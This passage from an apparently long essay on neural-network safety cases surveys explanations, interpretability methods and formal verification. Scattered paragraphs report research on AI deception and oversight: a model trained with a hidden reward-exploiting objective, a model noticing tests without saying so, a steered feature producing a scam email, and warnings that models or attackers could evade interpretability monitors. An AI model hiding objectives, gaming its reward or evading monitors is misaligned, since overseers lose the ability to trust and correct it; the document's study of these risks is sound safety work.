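In a safety case, a model mentioning a forbidden cue in its reasoning is strong evidence that the cue influenced the answer, but the absence of a mention is only weak evidence that it didn't. Suppose a model's reasoning names a cue in only a quarter of the cases where the cue decides the answer. If none of 300 transcripts mentions the cue, the rule of three puts the rate of mentions below 1% with 95% confidence, so the cue may still decide nearly 4% of answers. Engineers can measure how often the reasoning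 names a cue they plant, but not a cue they haven't thought of.

### From one output to the next

Even a perfectly faithful explanation covers only one output, while a safety claim also covers inputs the network has not yet seen. Such an explanation could show that the network gave a warning for this photograph because of the person, and that the stripes played no part. The same weights may still respond to stripes at night. Different inputs activate different units, so one network can follow one rule in bright pictures and another in dark ones. The bracket-judging networks in the last section had a rule that affected their answers only on unfamiliar strings, and a faithful explanation of an ordinary answer might not have revealed it.

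Engineers can collect many explanations, but they are a sample, so the rule of three applies. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one output in 10,000 is produced for an unsound reason under the same conditions, a reviewer would have to read 30,000 explanations and find a sound reason in every one. At one minute each, that would take 500 hours.

A single faithful explanation can refute a claim about a network, for example by showing that a detector responds to stripes rather than to the object it is meant to detect. Explanations are therefore worth examining, even though a set that reveals no faults proves little.

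Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, reach a similar balance. Their network predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. They ranked its 25 features by average contribution and showed the ranking to clinicians. Sedation level and oxygen supply ranked highest, consistent with medical guidance, while age, gender and ethnicity had almost no influence. The ranking used each feature's minimum value as its baseline, so it is open to the objection about baselines, but a gross shortcut would probably have shown up.

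Jia and colleagues also looked for the smallest changes to one patient's record that would reverse the prediction. At least five features had to change, which suggests that the network was not relying on a single reading. They state that one instance is not enough to show that the model is robust, and the corresponding goal in their safety argument remains marked as unfinished. They conclude that such methods have a valuable role in a safety case but cannot assure safety by themselves, and that a system like theirs will often need clinical trials as well.

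### Reliability instead of explanation

If trials are needed anyway to show whether a system works, explanations of its outputs may be unnecessary. The philosopher Alex London argued along these lines in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure how lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that the drugs worked justified prescribing them. London wanted regulators to hold AI systems to the same standard and to restrict each one to tasks for which tests had shown it to be accurate and reliable.

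Medicine also shows that a good explanation can mislead. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of danger, so doctors in the 1980s gave patients drugs that suppressed them. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, so the explanation of their effect was correct, but doctors could not tell from it whether patients would live.

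Requiring explanations can also have drawbacks. Logistic regression, a simpler model, would have let Jia and colleagues read off the weight of every feature directly. But given one patient who was ready to come off the ventilator and one who wasn't, it would have ranked them wrongly about 17% of the time, compared with 8% for the neural network. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* favours verifying what a system does over explaining it, partly because explanations can make users worse at noticing errors.

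London's argument is limited because a trial is evidence of reliability only as far as it resembles use. A drug is the same molecule everywhere and acts on a biology that patients largely share, but a network's input also depends on the make of the scanner, the archive software and the habits of the staff. The pneumonia networks in the last section could identify which department an X-ray came from, so a trial within that hospital could have shown good results that depended on its own departments and machines. A faithful explanation could have warned the researchers by showing which features the networks' reliability depended on, and so where it might fail. London would restrict networks to tested tasks, which partly solves this problem if "task" includes the equipment and the patients as well as the diagnosis.

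How much a trial can settle also depends on the failure rate that users will accept. The 457 clinicians were right only about 73% of the time without AI, so a trial with a few thousand patients can show whether a diagnostic system does better. No feasible trial is large enough to show that a system controlling an aircraft fails rarely enough, as the arithmetic of clean tests showed. Confidence in such a system has to come partly from knowing how the component works on all its inputs, which explanations of single outputs cannot provide.

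## Analysing how the whole network computes

If white-box evidence revealed the rule a whole network follows, it would remove both of Kurd and Kelly's obstacles, because engineers could use the rule to explain the outputs they have seen and predict the ones they haven't. In the network with one weight for the person and one for the stripes, an engineer who reads weights of 0.0 and 1.0 knows, without testing it, that this copy will miss a person on an unpainted road. Finding the rule is much harder in a network with millions or billions of weights.

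### Networks built from rules

In 2007, Kurd, Kelly and Austin proposed avoiding the difficulty with what they called a hybrid network, which starts from rules. People who know the task write down what they can as if–then rules, and a translation algorithm turns these into units and weights. Training then adjusts the weights to fit the data, and an extraction algorithm turns the trained network back into rules that engineers can read.

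One design they considered, the knowledge-based artificial neural network (KBANN), shows how the translation works. Suppose experts write "warn if the object is a person and is in the lane". The translation gives each of the two conditions a weight of 4 and makes the unit respond only if the sum exceeds 6. Both conditions together give 8, and one alone gives 4. A condition that the rule leaves out, such as whether the object is moving, starts with a weight of about zero. With invented but typical numbers, training might change the unit like this:

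| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for "is a person" | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Weight for "is in the lane" | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Weight for "is moving" | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Threshold | 6.0 | 6.2 |

After training, any two weights add up to at least 7.7, and no single weight reaches the threshold. The extracted rule is therefore "warn if at least two of the three conditions hold", and it covers all eight combinations, including any missing from the training data. An engineer can see that the network now warns about a deer running in the lane, which the experts' rule missed. It also warns about anyone walking along the pavement but ignores a fallen tree.

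Kurd, Kelly and Austin added hazard analysis to this cycle. Engineers examine the experts' rules before translation and the extracted rules between rounds of training. If they find a dangerous rule, they correct it by hand or collect new training examples. After certification, the network may keep learning, but only by adjusting its rules within fixed bounds.

The method needs inputs that already mean something to experts, who must write the initial rules. No expert can write a useful rule about the brightness of a single camera pixel, and deep learning succeeded on exactly the tasks for which nobody could supply such rules. Extracting rules also becomes unmanageable as the number of inputs grows. A unit with three on/off inputs has eight combinations to check, one with 20 has about a million, and one with 500 has about 10¹⁵⁰. KBANN's extraction algorithm avoids checking them all by treating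 similar weights as equal, which works because the experts' rules put the weights into groups. Weights that start from random values do not usually fall into such groups, so the extracted rules are either inaccurate or too numerous to read.

Researchers have also tried training networks to be easier to understand. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models while forcing most of the weights to be zero. They could then trace some simple behaviours, such as closing a quotation in program code with the right kind of mark, through a few units. They found it difficult to scale these models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them readable, so researchers who want to understand the largest models have to study models trained in the ordinary way.

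### A small network with a known algorithm

Researchers have worked out from their weights the algorithms that a few small networks learned in ordinary training. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. It first memorised those answers and did badly on the rest, but much later in training it began to get the rest right too.

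The trained network adds by rotation, as on a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

1. It turns each number *a* into an angle, 360° × *k* × *a* / 113, where *k* is a fixed whole number called a frequency, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. It combines the two numbers with the school formulas for adding angles, such as cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*. This gives the angle of the sum, and a full turn takes care of the remainder.
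3. It scores each possible answer *c* by how well its angle matches, using the cosine of 360° × *k* × (*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113. The answer with the highest score wins.

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998, so a slight error in the weights could reverse their order. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. The total depends only on how far *c* is from the right answer, in either direction. Comparing the right answer's total with 56 wrong-answer totals therefore covers all 12,769 questions, including the 70% that the network never saw in training.

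The researchers checked this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the answers much worse, while removing the other 51 improved them slightly. The five-frequency formula accounts for about 95% of the variation in the network's scores. To extend the conclusion from the formula to the network, engineers would have to show that the other 5% can never make a wrong answer score highest. The formal proofs in the next section start from this problem.

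A computer can try all 12,769 questions in a moment, so nobody needs the mechanism to establish that this network is correct. The example shows that ordinary training can produce an algorithm people can understand, and that knowing the algorithm lets them work out the network's answers to questions nobody has tried. Finding the algorithm took careful work on a one-layer network and a task whose mathematics people already understood.

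### Finding features in a large model

Larger networks are hard to understand one unit at a time because a single unit often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction in its internal activity.

Two units can hold three concepts this way. "Person" could be the activity (1, 0), "stripes" (−0.5, 0.87) and "rain" (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows 120° apart. To detect a concept, a later layer measures how far the activity points along its arrow and replaces negative results with zero. If only stripes are present, the measurement along "person" is −0.5, which becomes zero, so the concepts don't interfere. If a person and stripes are both present, each measures only 0.5, so the scheme works well only while few concepts are active at once. The first unit is active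 for all three concepts, so an engineer who looked at it alone would learn little.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover the arrows from recordings of the first network's activity. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied one to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Let *x* be the activity at one token, written as a list of numbers:

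```
f_i = max(0, e_i · x + c_i)
x̂ = b + sum over i of f_i × d_i
loss = average of ( |x − x̂|² + λ × sum over i of f_i × |d_i| )
```

The first line computes how strongly each feature *i* is active, using learned numbers *e_i* and *c_i*. The second rebuilds the activity by multiplying each feature's direction *d_i* by its strength, then adding up the results and a constant *b*. Training minimises the loss in the third line. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features. Without the factor |*d_i*|, training could reduce the second penalty by making strengths small and directions long.

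The penalty matters because many combinations of features can give the same activity. In the example, (1, 0) is "person" at strength 1, but it is also "person" at strength 2 with stripes and rain at strength 1 each, because the three arrows cancel out at equal strength. Both combinations rebuild the activity equally well, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the simpler description. It is an assumption that the network itself uses the simpler description.

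Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code, scam emails and deception. They then set features to chosen values and watched the output. The model normally refused to write an email requesting money, but it wrote a scam email when the scam-email feature was held at ten times its highest normal value. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but not how much it does so at normal values.

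### Tracing a circuit and intervening on it

A list of features shows what a model represents, but a safety engineer also needs to know how the model uses them to produce an output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers traced the paths from input to output, called circuits, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a readable substitute for parts of the model, with features that imitate what its neurons pass on to later layers. For a single prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one, then labelled the features and drew a diagram of the most influential links. The diagram also included error terms for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce.

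In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A direct link from Dallas to Austin would have given the same answer. To test whether the model used the intermediate step, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with those for California. The answer changed to Sacramento, as expected if the model worked in two steps.

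Circuits can also reveal what a model is doing before it shows in the output. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it". They found that Claude was already representing "rabbit", the word that ended its next line, before it began writing that line. They had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end.

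Such a replacement tests whether a part of the circuit matters. To test whether the circuit is enough, researchers keep it and switch off everything else. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. A circuit of 26 of them reproduced 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Joseph Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that such scores vary a great deal with choices such as whether researchers switch off a component by setting it to zero or to its average value. A safety case that cites a circuit's score must therefore also justify how it was measured.

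### How much of a large model these methods account for

Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variation in the middle layer's activity, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use. The researchers thought they were quite likely still orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in that layer. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing than training the model.

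The part of a model's activity that remains unexplained affects its behaviour. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers reconstructed part of GPT-4's activity from 16 million features and ran the rest of the model on the reconstruction. GPT-4 then performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

Circuit tracing has similar gaps. In a test on a small model, the substitute network used for tracing had the same most likely next token as the original in about half of cases. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts left out much of the computation. Showing that fewer than one output in 10,000 comes from a dangerous mechanism requires explaining nearly all outputs. Chris Olah, who leads this work at Anthropic, has said that a large fraction of what networks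 contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

The computing required also limits this approach. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, that training the substitute features for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time, and that doing so for the largest models is still infeasible.

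### Several explanations for one network

Even an explanation that looks complete may not be the only one that fits the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks, including one that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They found dozens of circuits inside it that each reproduced its outputs perfectly, and many different logical rules that fitted a single circuit. All of these explanations passed the usual tests.

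Sparse autoencoders can learn different features when only their random starting weights change. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activity from Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), they report that two runs shared only about 30% of their features. Both sets rebuild the activity about equally well, so an engineer who finds no feature for deception in one can't rule out finding it in the other. Researchers have also trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, and common quality scores were similar to the scores for trained models.

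Experiments sometimes settle such disagreements. Two teams described different algorithms in small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wilson Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and used it to partly reconcile the two accounts. Their account was complete enough to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, while the earlier ones gave no useful guarantee. Deriving a guarantee tests an explanation more strictly than fitting the observed behaviour does, because any missing part weakens the guarantee.

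A correct account of how one trained network computes also can't be assumed to hold for another. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that networks trained on the same kind of remainder arithmetic can learn a different algorithm from the rotating clock, depending on the architecture and the training settings. Both algorithms give the right answers, so correct outputs don't show which one a network has learned, and developers who retrain a network have to redo any safety argument based on its mechanism.

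### The return to single neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the belief that makes these substitutes necessary. He had helped to establish that belief. One of its best-known examples was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, which both have. He also describes a language neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Each step grew out of the one before, though someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron mixed unrelated things.

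Cammarata counts a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activity separately and calls each a pole. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, his project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, even by its most generous measure. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *I Can See Everything* that the two results aren't directly comparable because both the models and the methods differ. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata applied the new methods to 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons and found that about 70% had one main meaning. He warns that all such percentages depend on how much weak activity is counted and on what counts as one thing.

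*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's Fellows Program, reached a compatible result by examining what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron makes "John" more likely in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote a Gospel, so someone who studies only its inputs would think it mixes unrelated concepts. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, likewise trace part of the apparent mixing to shared spelling, as when a neuron responds to "bank" for both a lender and a riverside. Sparse autoencoders don't remove this problem, since 18% to 36% of their features blend different senses of a word.

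These findings would make white-box analysis easier, because engineers could study the network directly without training a substitute and arguing that it is faithful. But the tests measure typical behaviour. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in a language model, and its average loss rose by only 2.9%. A fault that affects one input in 10,000 would hardly change that average, so the removed activity could still cause such a fault.

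Tigges and colleagues also had another model use short descriptions of neurons to predict whether they would fire in a passage of text. The model was right 95% of the time when it had to tell passages where a neuron fires from random text. If its errors fall equally on both kinds of passage, and a neuron fires in one ordinary passage in 1,000, the model would predict about 50 firings that don't happen for each one that does. The researchers also state that some neurons mix unrelated meanings.

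Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. He also worries that neurons may do something dangerous only in combination. For example, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks, each harmless alone, might together take part in a harmful plan. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs and far more groups of three or more. Even with a correct description of every neuron, engineers would still have to find out which combinations matter.

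### A "test set for safety"

Templeton and colleagues described the hope that interpretability could be a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that seems safe in training will also be safe in use. They noted that the analysis must then hold on inputs unlike those it came from, especially if it is to support a safety case. They were optimistic for two reasons. First, their autoencoders were trained only on text, yet features such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures. Second, features often responded both to discussion of an idea and to examples of it, so a feature learned from essays about security flaws might also detect a flaw in real code.

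Both observations are encouraging because text and pictures differ greatly, but the researchers called them very preliminary and cautioned against inferring much. A few features that carry over do not show how often others fail to, and a safety case depends on that rate. The training data for the same autoencoders also contained no conversations in the format that the model uses with customers.

Other work shows that an explanation of a network can hold for some inputs and fail for others. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron shared an obvious theme within one collection of texts, but another collection suggested a different theme for the same neuron. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Dan Friedman and colleagues found that simplified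 versions of networks matched the originals on familiar data but less well on new kinds of input. Sometimes only the original handled the new inputs correctly, and sometimes only the simplified version did. An engineer who relied on the simplified version would have predicted the wrong behaviour in both cases.

Detectors built from internal features have the same weakness. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers including Nanda tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. A simple classifier trained directly on that activity did better than one that used features from sparse autoencoders, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons also usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although using single neurons requires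 no such examples.

The most direct evidence that an analysis carries over to new inputs is a successful prediction. Researchers write down what their account implies for inputs unlike those they analysed, run the network on such inputs and count the failures. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues did roughly this with networks that judged strings of brackets, and often predicted the rule that a network would follow on unfamiliar strings. Tests that removed the internal patterns behind those predictions indicated that some networks' answers did not depend on them, yet the patterns still helped to predict the rules those networks followed. In those networks the patterns were signs of the rule rather than causes of it, so the successful predictions did not establish the mechanism.

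testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire work, recalls that researchers took up this kind of analysis in order to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. For that purpose, it matters less how well a description predicts neurons on ordinary text than how well it does on the inputs that nobody had in mind. Engineers can also watch the size of the error term, since an input on which the autoencoder rebuilds the activity badly is one that the account does not cover. But a small error does not show that the labels on the features still fit.

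Barez and colleagues add that these tools fail silently. If a feature stops tracking its concept under new conditions, a monitor that relies on it keeps showing that everything is normal. They recommend that developers continuously test the tools on data from real use and combine them with checks on the model's outputs.

### Whether to count interpretability as safety evidence

In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that understanding how AI systems work is urgent. He called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", a passage that *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes. He argued that developers grow models rather than design them, so they cannot rule out dangers such as deception, which a model might hide from any test of its outputs. He expected very powerful systems within a few years and considered it unacceptable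 for people to know so little about how they work. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

Nanda replied the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He agrees that looking inside models is useful, but doubts that this or any other current approach will be highly reliable. To show that a model is not deceptive, researchers would have to show that it has no mechanism for deception, which would require understanding nearly everything in the network. Current methods leave large errors, and nobody can tell whether the unexplained part contains something important. He wants developers to use interpretability as one layer of protection among several, alongside behavioural tests and monitoring.

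Some evidence suggests that examining a model's internals helps to uncover hidden objectives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and it failed. The successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data, so internal analysis does not fully explain their success.

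Internal analysis can also reveal when a model recognises a test without mentioning it, which black-box testing can miss. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model registered that it was being tested but did not write this. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed these findings by other methods.

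White-box evidence can also refute a claim that a model's outputs seem to support. Some developers try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model and judge their success by how poorly it then answers questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap's analysis of neurons suggests that most of the methods they tested hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

In 2026, Barez and colleagues asked whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the most serious failures. If researchers search a substitute model and find no deceptive circuits, the original may still contain one, because the two models can compute the same output in different ways. Barez and colleagues also warn that attackers could design inputs to avoid the circuits that developers monitor, and that capable models might learn to encode information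 in forms that are hard to analyse. They nonetheless expect internal analysis to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest, since a tool can find most problems and still fall far short of high reliability. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a hidden flaw, and an audit finds nothing. If such audits detect 90% of flaws and raise no false alarms, the chance falls to about 1.1%. That is a large improvement for one audit, but the evidence is still much too weak to support a claim about rare catastrophic failures. The 90% would also have to be measured on models with deliberately planted flaws, and nobody knows how closely those flaws resemble the ones that ordinary training produces.

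## Formal proof and the missing specification

A proof can support a claim about every input, while an audit that finds 90% of hidden flaws can't. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, describe verification using a precondition, which picks out a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which states what the outputs must satisfy. Verifying the network means proving that every input that meets the precondition gives an output that meets the postcondition. This doesn't require running the network on each input, so the set can be infinite. If the property is false, a good tool finds a counterexample, an input that breaks it.

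### A proof about two units

Consider a network with one input and two units:

```
f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)
```

ReLU is a common rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. The precondition is that *x* lies between 0 and 2, and the postcondition is that *f*(*x*) is never negative.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. When *x* lies between 0 and 2, so does ReLU(*x*). Since *x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The method therefore bounds *f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1) between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2, which does not determine its sign. The true range is 0 to 1, because *f*(*x*) equals *x* up to *x* = 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. The computed range is too wide because the method allows *x* to be 0 in one unit and 2 in the other, although both receive the same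 *x*.

Splitting the range at *x* = 1, where the second unit switches on, fixes this:

| Range of *x* | ReLU(*x*) | ReLU(*x* − 1) | *f*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

Neither half goes below zero, so *f* is not negative for any *x* between 0 and 2. The upper limit of 2 is still too high. Cutting the range into smaller pieces brings the limit closer to 1, but it never reaches 1.

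Modern tools do better by keeping track of *x* itself and bounding each uncertain unit between two straight lines. For *x* between 0 and 2, ReLU(*x* − 1) is never above *x*/2 and never below *x* − 1, while ReLU(*x*) is *x*. So *f*(*x*) is at least *x* − *x*/2, which is never negative, and at most *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. This gives the exact range without splitting. In larger networks the gaps between the lines and the units' outputs add up from layer to layer, and once the bounds are too loose the tool has to split again.

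### Why the cost can explode

Splitting at *x* = 1 settled whether the second unit was on or off. Each uncertain unit has two such states, so a tool that settles *n* of them one after another may face 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. No known method for NP-complete problems avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

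Having few inputs helps a great deal, because many combinations of states cannot occur. In *f*, for example, the second unit can't be on while the first is off. A layer of 50 units can have at most about 2.4 million combinations of states with five inputs, but all 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) are possible with 50 or more.

### Collision avoidance, where proof works

ACAS Xu tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers computed the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, engineers trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 units and five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs score the possible advice, which is to carry on ("clear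 of conflict") or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly.

Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these checked only individual points in a continuous range of inputs. Comparing a network with the table also covers only individual points, the table's entries. Katz and colleagues proved properties that hold between those points too. When the other aircraft is directly ahead, under precisely specified conditions, none of the 42 networks they checked ever advises "clear of conflict". Often, once they had split about 10% of the units into active and inactive cases, the states of all the others followed.

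Proving one property took about 110 hours for 41 of the networks, and the tool ran out of time on the other four. By 2026, three tools could each settle all 186 of the standard ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 of the properties and refuting 47.

The researchers could also check the networks against the table. In one case the tool found an input for which a network contradicted the table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. In another case the mistake was in the written property, even though the task had only seven inputs and a complete table of answers. Katz and colleagues had required that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This failed on 35 of the 36 networks they tested, but they later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating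 their previous advice.

Proof also suits other controllers with few inputs. The European Space Agency project *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) computes limits on quantities such as a spacecraft's distance of closest approach. The limits hold for every starting point in a region, whereas random simulation would check only a sample of them.

### What the tools can do now

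Researchers hold a yearly competition between verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of 13 tools on a collection of 3,618 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. These are some of its results:

| Network | Weights | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
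|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but in some of its questions only one pixel can change, which leaves few units uncertain. The transformers are tiny, but they use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The tool proved no properties of the traffic-sign readers, one of which gets 96% of German test signs right, and in most cases it found harmful changes to the image. The shares in the table also depend on who set the questions, since some teams removed the easy ones.

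The test closest to pedestrian detection used a much smaller version of the object detector YOLO on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The task was to prove that at least one of its boxes still identifies the same object however the pixels change within a small limit. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

A safety case that relies on such a proof also has to argue that the tool works correctly. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while no other tool got beyond 123. Few of those questions have a known counterexample, so the competition could not show whether ACT was right. The organisers want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

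Rounding is a further difficulty, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but computers round at every step. A property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic may therefore fail on the onboard computer. The organisers fixed the software versions so that borderline cases would give the same result each time, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show how another implementation would behave.

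### A small ball around one image

Most questions about image networks concern robustness. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green makes a network read a red traffic light as green. A robustness certificate is a proof that a network will still label a given image correctly if no pixel value changes by more than a set amount. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a tool can produce such a proof.

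Ladner and colleagues list certified accuracies for networks that the team that created one set of questions trained with the best current methods. CIFAR-10 has small images in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 255.

| Images | Allowed change per value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
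| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

Part of the gap comes from the tools, which ran out of time on 6.6% of the test images in the first row, so the true figure there could be as high as 72.6%. But training a network to resist larger changes also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, by 26 percentage points between the first two rows. A network that misclassifies four in ten ordinary images is no use in a car, whatever can be proved about the rest.

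A certificate covers a set of images called a ball. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If each can change by up to 8 in either direction, the ball contains about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures, but that is only about one in every 10³⁶¹⁸ possible pictures of that size. Most of the pictures outside the ball look like noise, and no camera will ever produce them. But the next real photograph is also outside the ball, because if a pedestrian takes even one step to the left, the pixels along the edge of their coat change by far more than 8.

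Engineers could run the verification tool on every new image to check whether nearby images get the same answer, but this wouldn't show whether the answer is right, because nobody has labelled the new image. For example, the two-weight network that learned to respond to stripes outputs 0 for a person on an unpainted road. Changing both inputs by less than 0.5 keeps the output below the warning threshold, so the network's failure to warn is provably robust.

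Certified accuracy on a test set, like ordinary accuracy, is only an estimate from a sample of how the network will perform on new images from the same source.

### Nobody can write down "pedestrian"

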